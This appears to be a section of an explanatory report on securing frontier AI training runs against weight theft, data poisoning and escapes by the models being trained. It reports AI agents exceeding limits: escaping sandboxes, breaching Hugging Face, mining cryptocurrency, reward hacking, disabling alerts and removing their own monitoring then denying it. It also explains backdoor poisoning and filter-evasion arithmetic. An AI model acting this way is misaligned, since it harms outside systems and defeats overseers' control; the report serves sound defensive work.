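The draft also requires chips with protections that are not yet fully available. A GPU is connected to an ordinary computer, called its host, and an intruder who controls the host may be able to reach the GPU's memory. Thiergart and colleagues want the GPU itself to deny that access, so that taking over the host would not be enough to read or alter the weights. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, this protection depends on the host's processor. Commercial chip makers also do not design against physical attacks. They have to add such features before manufacturing begins, so a developer who wants them must ask years ahead.

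### Limiting how fast data can leave

Thiergart and colleagues also propose a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave an enclave. The limit works even if nobody notices a theft in progress, because weights are so large. RAND puts those of leading models in the terabytes. The draft does not set a figure for the limit, so take 2 terabytes of weights and a limit of 1 megabit per second as an example:

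- 2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The thief would need to use the whole connection, undisturbed, for half a year. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to 46 days, so a developer should base the limit on the compressed size. The same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens of ordinary text per second, at roughly four bytes per token, which is enough for a good deal of useful work. The method fails if the outputs that must leave are nearly as large as the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outputs first, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

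The limit does little against tampering, because it applies to outgoing data and an attacker needs to get something in. Limiting incoming traffic to the same rate would not help much either. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, or some 1.7 megabytes, which would arrive in about 13 seconds. A harmful edit to the training code might be a single line. An incoming limit would slow an attacker who tried to replace the whole model over the network, since a complete set of poisoned weights would take as long to bring in as a stolen set would take to remove.

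Most of the other controls offer some protection against both threats.

| Control | Guards against | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network segmentation | both | attacks that use permitted connections |
| Least privilege | both | misuse of access that a job requires |
| Two-person approval | both | collusion, or a change the approver misreads |
| Signed code, run only by exception | both | harmful code that passed review |
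| Air gap | both | insiders, and poison in data carried across |
| Weight enclave | both | harmful code or data approved for use inside |
| Root of trust and attestation | both | flaws in the approved firmware or the chip's design |
| Limit on outgoing data | theft | small secrets, and nearly all tampering |
| Staging area | tampering | poison that the detectors do not recognise |
| Write-once storage and signed checkpoints | tampering | poison already present when someone stores or signs the file |

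### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. They propose five sensitivity levels for jobs, with a new check every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff would fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and candidates for the two highest levels would also be interviewed, along with their references. But a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may legally use, and a foreign intelligence service could prepare a recruit to pass. Thiergart and colleagues think developers may need government help, perhaps through classified contracts or new legal powers. These limits matter especially for tampering, because people who pass the checks can change a training run from inside.

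The draft's treatment of hostile data is even less settled. Thiergart and colleagues require a staging area but acknowledge that the best available detectors are not good enough against a sophisticated attacker. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a model of any size, and a filter catches 99.9% of such documents, an attacker needs to plant 250,000 documents for 250 to get through. They estimate that this would still be less than 0.0003% of the text needed to train a model with 5 trillion weights. A stricter filter might catch more poisoned documents, but it would also discard more good data and make the model worse.

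It's also unclear how a developer could train one model across several sites. Enclaves in different places may not connect to each other directly, and anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted drives. Training across sites normally means exchanging gradients, which contain one number for every weight. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights at two bytes each, a gradient would be about 64 gigabytes. Sending it once at 1 megabit per second would take about six days, and pretraining needed more than 600,000 updates. Thiergart and colleagues mention carrying gradients between sites once a day as a speculative alternative for reinforcement learning. Otherwise a developer would have to fit the whole run into one facility.

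### The dispute over cost

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October 2026 that air-gapping AI data centres would bring heavy overhead, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. InfoCom reports his reasoning that cutting the data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. Adler also questioned whether the safety gained would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

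Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, expects a similar inconvenience but considers it worth accepting. *What went wrong* (Gold, 2026) quotes her as saying that stricter isolation "might require flying engineers out to a data center". She was talking about tests of risky models, which engineers could run on occasional visits. Adler's objection is stronger for training runs, which need attention for months.

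Under the draft standard, researchers might not have to move to Iowa. Thiergart and colleagues allow the air-gapped network to include remote offices, for example in San Francisco. Encrypted links would connect these offices to the data centres, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. Researchers would have to work in a shielded office without their phones. The arrangement also depends on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a determined state, which the draft lists as unresolved. If no one can, Adler is largely right about what an air gap would require.

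Isolation can also slow research. An OpenAI security engineer wrote anonymously in September 2026 that training draws on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments involved. Each change may need a new permission or a review. Banerjee and Aarne call such burdens "productivity taxes" and say they keep companies from adopting many of the controls.

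OpenAI said in August that stronger isolation of its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, partly to strengthen these systems, and its largest planned run was still on hold. The company gave no figure for the cost of isolation, but it estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

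By October, OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models without internet access anyway, using stored web pages instead of live ones, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic had started restricting its newest models' access two weeks earlier. These measures limit what the models can reach, while an air gap around the whole cluster would also cut off employees who work remotely. Still, two competitors accepted some of the drawbacks within the same month, which weakens the worry about acting alone.

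That worry also matters less for tampering than for some other risks, because a developer that keeps saboteurs out of its own run gets a more trustworthy model whatever its rivals do. It may still lose time. To reduce that loss, the SL5 Task Force wants developers to prepare the buildings, chips and staff early, then adopt the full restrictions within six months of deciding they need them. Until then, their runs would have weaker protection, and if someone planted a backdoor in that period, the developer could carry it into the new enclave with the checkpoint.

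## Isolating a model that acts while it is trained

The controls around a training cluster mostly restrict people. In reinforcement learning with tools, the developer also has to restrict the model, which runs commands, edits files and visits web pages during training. It can't learn to do these things without doing them, so the developer gives it a sandbox, where its mistakes do little damage.

A partly trained model makes a lot of mistakes, and may delete files it needs or start a program that never ends. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's agent model ROME, describes ROCK, a system that gives every task its own sandbox so that a crash or a damaged file affects only that task. ROCK can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. Separate sandboxes also keep the rewards comparable, because an attempt that began with files left over from another would be an attempt at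 a different problem.

Models in training also tend to be riskier than finished ones. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) points out that they may not have completed their safety training.

### Containers, virtual machines and network limits

Developers build sandboxes from containers, virtual machines or both. A container is a set of ordinary programs that the operating system limits to part of the machine, such as one folder of files and a fixed share of the memory. Containers start quickly and use few resources. But all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to read a file or send data. If the kernel has a flaw, a program in one container may be able to take over the whole machine. A container specialist summed this up as "Containers don't contain" in iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's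 accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. A program that takes over this kernel still controls only the simulated computer. To escape, it must exploit a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, and a hypervisor usually accepts far fewer kinds of request than a kernel does. However, virtual machines need more memory and take longer to start. These delays add to training time, and *Let It Flow* cites a finding that interaction with the environment can already take more than 15% of it.

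Containers and virtual machines protect the computer that hosts the sandbox, but they don't protect other computers. A model with an open internet connection can attack a website without leaving its sandbox. Preventing this requires blocking all network traffic except to approved destinations. The strictest version approves no destinations, but many tasks need something from outside, such as a software package. Every approved service becomes part of the boundary, and a flaw in one may expose everything that service can reach.

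| Boundary | What it separates | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | programs that share one machine | a flaw in the shared kernel |
| Virtual machine | a simulated computer from the real one | a flaw in the hypervisor, or signals through shared hardware |
| Network limit | the sandbox from other computers | a wrong setting, or a flaw in an approved service |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes using all three kinds of boundary. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate the work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

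### What can go wrong without isolation

Developers have three reasons to isolate a model during training: it can harm outside systems, learn from hostile material, and find answers it was supposed to work out.

A model can affect outside systems without any hostile aim. In one internal test, OpenAI told a model to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. To follow the benchmark's instructions, the model got around its sandbox's restrictions and published the results. OpenAI noted that earlier models would have stopped at such a barrier. The harm was slight, but the same persistence could do much more damage on a task that involves attacking software.

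Many developers train a student model on recordings of a stronger model, the teacher, as it uses websites and tools. Hostile material can enter training through these recordings. An attacker who controls one of the websites or tools can hide a prompt injection in it, without access to the training data or the developer's systems. If the teacher obeys the injection, the student learns from the recording to do the same. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) call this environment poisoning in *Malice in Agentland*.

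They tested it in a simulated shop, where an agent handles customer requests with software tools, and on a set of realistic websites. In both, the planted instructions were for the agent to send a user's private information to the attacker's server. For the websites, other models checked the quality of the teacher's recordings, and only poisoned recordings that passed went into the training data.

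| | Simulated shop | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights |
| Poisoned examples | 200 of about 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 92% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, before and after | 23%, then 44% | 0.6%, then 16% |

The students sometimes obeyed the injection even before fine-tuning, so the poison's effect is the rise from 17% to 100% and from 41% to 92%. The students also got much better at their ordinary tasks, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have considered the training a success.

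Filtering the recordings left many poisoned examples in place. Boisvert and colleagues tried four models built to flag harmful content. On the website data, the best one caught 69% of the poisoned examples with no false alarms but missed more than 370. In a separate test with poison placed directly in the data, 225 examples were enough to have some effect. On the shop data, the most sensitive filter caught only 21% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged half of the clean ones.

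Later reinforcement learning didn't remove the behaviour either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a directly poisoned shop agent for three more rounds on 200 clean tasks. Its task completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack still worked more than 99% of the time. The reward depended only on whether the agent finished the task, and an agent can finish a task while leaking data.

The students were small, and the researchers tested them with the same injected text that the teacher had seen, so they might not follow differently worded injections. The experiment still shows how brief exposure to a hostile page can cause a lasting change in a model's behavior. Even a sandbox that fully contains the model's actions doesn't prevent this if it lets such pages in.

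The remaining reason for isolation concerns the reward. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, which Boisvert and colleagues used for their extra training, the model tries each task several times. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

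Training makes actions from attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those from attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail honestly and score 0, while the eighth looks up the answer online and scores 1. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each honest one gets about −0.4.

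Without the cheat, all eight attempts would have scored 0, and the model would have learned nothing from the task. On problems too hard for a model, cheating can therefore be the only behaviour that training strengthens. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. Blocking internet access stops the model from looking up answers online, but leaves shortcuts inside the sandbox. OpenAI found that one agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software, had used a flaw in its testing interface to access the original. The agent copied it into its answer and received a high reward.

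### ROME

In December 2025, ROME's developers described one of the first public cases of a model exceeding its limits during training. Their cloud provider's firewall had flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. At first they suspected an ordinary break-in or a bad network setting. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training logs, they found that the agent's actions had caused the traffic. It had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the GPUs for mining, although no task had called for either.

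The limit on outgoing traffic failed. ROCK can restrict each sandbox's network access, but in this case the warning came from the cloud provider's firewall, not from anything that monitored the model. The developers responded partly by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

A much larger incident took place at OpenAI in July 2026, during an evaluation rather than a training run. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well several models could attack software, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. Agents running mainly on one unreleased research model got past the network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

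The agents were trying to find answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most agents already had the right answer to submit but believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so much of the intrusion couldn't have improved their scores.

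The agents regained internet access on 8 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July. Hugging Face had disclosed an intrusion by then, and OpenAI connected the alert to that intrusion the next day.

The behaviour had begun earlier, during training. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, in a reinforcement learning run, and agents reached the internet without permission two weeks later. One internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. In OODA Loop's *What Happened*, a critic says that models in training used the board to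 share ways to cheat and "were trained on that basis".

OpenAI's own findings support much of that criticism, though the company says only that the behaviour reinforced in training may have contributed to what happened in July. The evaluation's weak safeguards also mattered. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

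No monitor was reading the agents' reasoning during the evaluation. OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay was an easier test than a live incident because OpenAI had already studied the incident and used it to improve its monitors.

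In August, OpenAI announced the two-week pause and stronger isolation of its research systems. It was the first time the company had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had also concluded that Astra, an upcoming model, might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

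OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any code a model writes. It also monitors all reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated reviewers. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

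### The run of 20 September

OpenAI had also replaced the live internet with what it calls an "offline world", a large collection of stored web pages that models can search and browse. On 20 September, a model in training found a way out of it. The model had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. When the search tool returned nothing useful, the model used a misconfigured network service to send its questions to a public chatbot.

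Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l'accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that the monitoring system sent a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, and someone cancelled the run by hand almost two and a half hours later. Under the 30-minute rule from August, staff should have paused it about 42 minutes after the first reply.

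OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers and decided not to resume training that model. It also paused training its other most advanced models for 11 days.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out guidelines for deciding when such training should go ahead. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule wouldn't have helped on 20 September, because a reviewer acknowledged the alert within minutes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes a more relevant proposal, in which the alert system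 itself would pause the affected run before it causes harm.

OpenAI also used the pause to attack its own sandboxes. It ran teams of agents on the models best at cyberattacks and gave them isolated copies of its research infrastructure, along with code and configuration details. The agents looked for ways to reach an outside server, cross internal boundaries or contact agents on other tasks. They escaped from virtual machines, found previously unknown software flaws and passed messages through shared hardware.

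But they found no way onto the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. Their failure to find such a route is good evidence that the isolation would hold against an attacker of the same skill, especially since a model in training wouldn't normally have the code and configuration details. It is weaker evidence about the next, more capable model, or about routes that are hard to use or easy to notice. A model using a monitored route can still do harm if nobody stops the run in time, as happened in September. Outside evaluators have cautioned that they have not verified all the fixes, according to Diario TI.

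OpenAI now runs such a campaign before every frontier training run and keeps testing between them. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page.

### Anthropic and other developers

In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might warrant a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By October it had cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations of its agents. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that the restriction will last until the company can guarantee control of them.

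A review that Anthropic began in July found that its models exploited flaws in websites, including some run by US government agencies. One agent sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests* reports that Anthropic blamed its training environments, which may have taught models that finding loopholes would earn a reward. The company has built tools to block this behaviour and plans to move its internal agents onto central, better-isolated systems.

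Anthropic announced its internet cut-off for evaluations, whereas OpenAI's covers frontier training and most evaluations. If Anthropic is right about the cause, taking evaluations offline protects outside websites but doesn't correct what the models have learned. Correcting that would require changing the training environments and their rewards.

Other organisations have had similar incidents. In July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real website during testing and altered its database, according to iFeng. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic models in its cyber tests. Most of these cases come from evaluations, perhaps because that is where developers deliberately test dangerous skills. Training runs may also get less scrutiny, so the public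 record doesn't reliably show how often models break out during training.

### Is offline training enough?

Training offline does the most to protect outside systems, because a model cannot damage a website it cannot reach, whatever it has learned to do. But the isolation can fail, as it did in the run of 20 September, when the model was supposed to be offline.

OpenAI's research systems still have some outside connections for collecting measurements, storing logs and checking identities. The company's red-team agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since patched the services and tightened the limits on them. A full air gap would have removed these connections, but letting researchers run experiments remotely requires some of them.

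Offline training protects less well against hostile content. If someone planted a prompt injection on a page before OpenAI copied it, the copy contains the injection too. Storing pages does make the problem more manageable, because an attacker can no longer change a page between visits. The developer can also scan the whole collection and, after finding a hostile page, look up which training tasks used it. But Boisvert and colleagues' results suggest that scanning would miss a lot of hostile content. OpenAI's guidelines recommend red teaming the stored pages as well as the sandbox.

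Isolation also only partly prevents reward hacking. A developer can leave known answers out of the stored pages, but a model can still exploit a weak grader or a flaw in its testing interface. OpenAI is therefore also expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. Under its guidelines, developers should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. If these graders work well, an agent stuck on an impossible problem will have a better option than trying to break out. A poor grader could teach the model to give up too soon or to hide its cheating better.

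OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. Monitoring, its other main protection during training, also has weaknesses. In early October, one of OpenAI's agents switched off alerts to the security team during an internal coding task, and another removed its own monitoring module and then denied it, Clubic reports. OpenAI said both had taken ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards. Neither case happened in a training run, but a developer that uses agents to maintain its software needs to deny those agents access to the monitors.

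Training offline also makes practice less realistic. Frontier models have to practise finding information, operating websites and using software. iFeng points out that dropping those tasks would make training differ from the work models do later. OpenAI's stored web is a compromise that can teach a model to search, compare sources and follow links, but a saved page can't confirm a booking or show today's price. Developers can build working imitations of such sites, though each takes effort and will differ from the real one in some way. Engadget reports that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. It is still unclear how much ability a model loses by training this way.

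An artificial setting might also affect safety, because a model that can tell stored pages from the live web might learn to behave well only on stored pages. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which a run must stop. A more convincing offline world could reduce this problem but would take more work to build and check.

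OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve. Until then, its models will first use the live web after training, when the company relies less on sandboxes and more on the model's own behaviour. Offline training gives the company little chance to observe that behaviour under real conditions.

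## Detecting tampering that isolation did not prevent

An isolated training run still uses outside data, and employees can still change the run, so the developer also needs ways to detect tampering after it happens. Some checks compare the run with a record of what should have happened, and others search the data or weights for signs of an attack.

### Signed checkpoints and logs

A developer who signs each checkpoint can catch a model swap or any edit to the stored file. The signature covers the file's hash, or cryptographic checksum, which would change completely if even one of Olmo 3's 32 billion weights were altered. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the signed record for each checkpoint also list its data sources, training settings and evaluation results.

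A signature can't show whether the weights were already wrong when the program saved them. There is no reference hash to check them against, because the only way to find the correct hash after an update is to carry out the update.

Logs fill part of this gap. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record every filter and change they apply to the data, the source and date of each web page, and the model that wrote each synthetic example. Investigators can rarely detect an attack from these records alone, but they can use them to work backwards from a symptom, as ROME's developers did with the cryptocurrency mining. A developer who learns that a data supplier was compromised can look up which batches used its data and return to a checkpoint saved before the first of those batches. This only works if the saboteur couldn't edit the logs, which is a reason to keep them in write-once storage.

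### Replaying part of a run

A training log lists the data and code that supposedly produced a checkpoint. An auditor can check the log by rerunning the logged steps from the previous checkpoint and comparing the results. The comparison is difficult because the same data and code usually give slightly different weights each time.

Repeating the same training run on a different chip can produce slightly different weights because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips split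 them differently. An auditor who repeats the training and gets slightly different weights therefore can't tell whether rounding or a few poisoned documents caused the difference.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) describe a training run that avoids this problem. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens, using software that always adds numbers in the same order. The software also produces the same random numbers on any chip and supplies the data in the same order however many machines are running. An auditor can replay any step on one ordinary computer and should get the same bits. Gensyn published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so that many volunteers can each check a small part of the run.

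Checking only part of a training run can work well when tampering is spread out. If an attacker slipped 250 undeclared documents into the run at random points and auditors replayed a random 1% of it, the auditors' chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the attacker packed all the documents into one short stretch, that chance would fall to about 1%. But Souly and colleagues found that an attacker needs more poisoned data when it is concentrated in fewer batches.

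Exact replay slows training. On six machines, Gensyn's software ran about five times slower than standard software, and computing the hashes added roughly six seconds to every step. At a fifth of the speed, Olmo 3's 44.5 days of pretraining would have taken more than seven months.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes an earlier method, in which the developer logs its rounding decisions so that an auditor with a different type of GPU can copy them. The method produced identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU for models as large as GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. If the auditor's final hash differs from the developer's, the two compare hashes at the midpoint of the run, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. In a run of 600,000 steps, they would need about 20 comparisons to find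 the disputed step.

Replaying a training run checks whether the declared data and code produced the weights, so it can expose a backdoor that someone planted with undeclared data. It won't expose poisoning from a web page that the developer's crawler collected, because that page is part of the declared data and the replay will reproduce its effect.

### Proof of training data

Regulators and customers may also doubt a developer's account of its own training run. A "proof of training data" is a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider of which data produced a model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) defined a closely related problem, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed a way to tackle it that takes little compute and doesn't require replaying the training run bit for bit.

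Their main test relies on the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just trained on. For any training example, the verifier calculates

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

where held-out text is similar text that the developer kept out of training. Memorisation should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example, then fade. If a developer invents a checkpoint or lies about most of the data behind it, the peak will be missing. The verifier can test every checkpoint with a 1% sample of the data.

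Choi and colleagues also make developers derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one character of the dataset would change both, which prevents a dishonest developer from searching for a false dataset that leads to the same final weights. They put the total computing needed for these new tests at 1.3% of the original amount.

In experiments on a small version of GPT-2, the tests detected several kinds of false record, including one in which the developer joined checkpoints from two different runs to hide the early part of the second. The memorisation test didn't detect undeclared additions to the data, because a verifier can't test examples it doesn't know about. However, adding 5% computer code to one segment of the run made the weights move suspiciously far, and retraining that segment confirmed the problem. A few hundred poisoned documents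 would be a far smaller addition, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors. It is therefore better suited to catching a developer who lies about a large part of a run than to catching a saboteur who changes a little of it. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its training data during the run.

### Watching the loss

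Developers already log the loss, so they can check it for signs of tampering with little extra work. Damaged weights can make the loss jump, but a small amount of poisoned data barely changes it. If one of Olmo 3's batches of 8 million tokens included a poisoned document of 1,700 tokens, and the document's loss per token were 10 higher than that of ordinary text, the average loss for the batch would rise by only about 0.002.

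Alarms can also have innocent causes. About 2,000 updates into training OPEN-1B, the gradients in one part of the model began to grow out of control while the rest trained normally. Donaghy and colleagues replaced the suspected causes one at a time and traced the fault to the component that reduces the precision of the weights. A saboteur who wanted to waste a company's time could plant a similar fault, and the company couldn't tell from the loss and gradient curves whether it was deliberate.

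A dishonest developer can also fake the loss curve. Choi and colleagues simulated this by blending two real checkpoints to create a series of fake ones. With carefully chosen blends, the loss on held-out text looked normal, but the memorisation test still detected the fake checkpoints.

### How good would a data filter have to be?

Developers can screen data for poison before the model trains on it. To check that nobody has weakened a filter, Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary testing, which means planting known bad samples that the filter should catch. If some get through, the filter may be broken or compromised. The developer has to track the canaries and remove any that get through, or they will poison the model.

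Developers can also use canaries to measure how well a filter works. The filter would have to catch about 3,000 canaries in a row before a developer could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of such samples. The result applies only to poison that resembles the canaries. An insider who knows which samples are canaries could write a filter that catches those and little else.

Banerjee and Aarne's estimate for a filter that catches 99.9% of poison rests on this arithmetic:

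- 250 documents × 1,150 tokens = about 287,000 tokens of poison that must get through
- 287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens that the attacker must plant
- 5 trillion weights × 20 tokens per weight = 100 trillion tokens of training data
- 287 million ÷ 100 trillion = 0.00029% of the data

With a filter that catches 99%, the attacker would need only 29 million tokens.

The weakest assumption is that 250 documents would be enough for a model this large. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 to plant their harmful command. If an attacker needed that many to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, they would have to plant 500 million. At 1,150 tokens each, these would make up more than half a percent of the data, making the attack much harder. Document length matters less, since using the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' own documents would raise the attacker's share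 only to 0.00042%.

The calculation also assumes that every poisoned document has the same independent one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the filter. In practice, documents written in the same way will tend to pass or fail together. An attacker who can study the filter may find a way of writing them that always passes, and so need only the original 250 documents. An attacker who cannot study it may have all 250,000 blocked, especially if they are similar enough for the developer to remove them as duplicates. Keeping the filter's design secret is therefore more valuable than the calculation suggests.

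Banerjee and Aarne point out that they also assume the filter raises no false alarms, which favours the developer. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean text, it would discard a trillion good tokens along with the 287 million poisoned ones. Reviewers trying to recover the good text would find about 3,500 clean tokens for every poisoned one.

### Phantom Transfer

A filter can only catch poisoned data that differs detectably from clean data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poison that looked almost entirely ordinary. In their scenario, a company fine-tunes a model to give shorter answers. A teacher model wrote brief answers to a standard set of 52,000 requests, under hidden instructions to love a particular target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. The researchers then removed every answer in which about 100 search patterns or another model could find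 a hint of the target. The remaining answers were bland, such as "A software intermediary" in reply to a request to explain what an API is.

Models trained on these answers still picked up the preference, even when the teacher model came from a different company. The researchers measured the preference with 50 questions such as "Name your favourite...". Models trained on a clean version of the answers almost never named the target.

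The main filters looked for unusual word frequencies or used a model as a judge. None flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the judge exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted. The ordinary versions of the two filters flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean examples, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. Both filters caught every example in an older backdoor dataset with a conspicuous trigger word.

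The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the remaining data. For comparison, the researchers also removed 10% of examples at random.

| Target | Random removal | Judge told about the attack | Another model rewrites every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

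Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too pessimistic about rewriting. Rewriting more than halved the effect for three of the four targets, although it didn't remove the preference, and the effect increased for the UK. None of the 11 defences they tried reliably stopped the attack.

This attack needs far more access than planting web pages. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for pretraining. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, and most of the experiments used only poisoned answers. The likely attacker is therefore an insider, a data supplier or someone who has compromised the teacher model. Against such an attacker, a trustworthy record of which model wrote each example may help more than another filter.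 Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poisoning.

### Scanning the weights for a backdoor

If poisoned data gets past the filters, a developer can still examine the trained model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to reconstruct an unknown trigger. Backdoored models tend to reproduce fragments of the poisoned data when prompted with the markers of their chat format. The scanner collects this text and picks out phrases that might be triggers.

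It then runs the model with each candidate phrase and looks for signs of a backdoor. One sign is in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. A real trigger draws attention to itself almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. Another sign is that the output becomes much less varied, because the model switches to the planted response.

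*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models that gave a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. The scanner was less reliable on backdoors whose output varies, recovering a working trigger for most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

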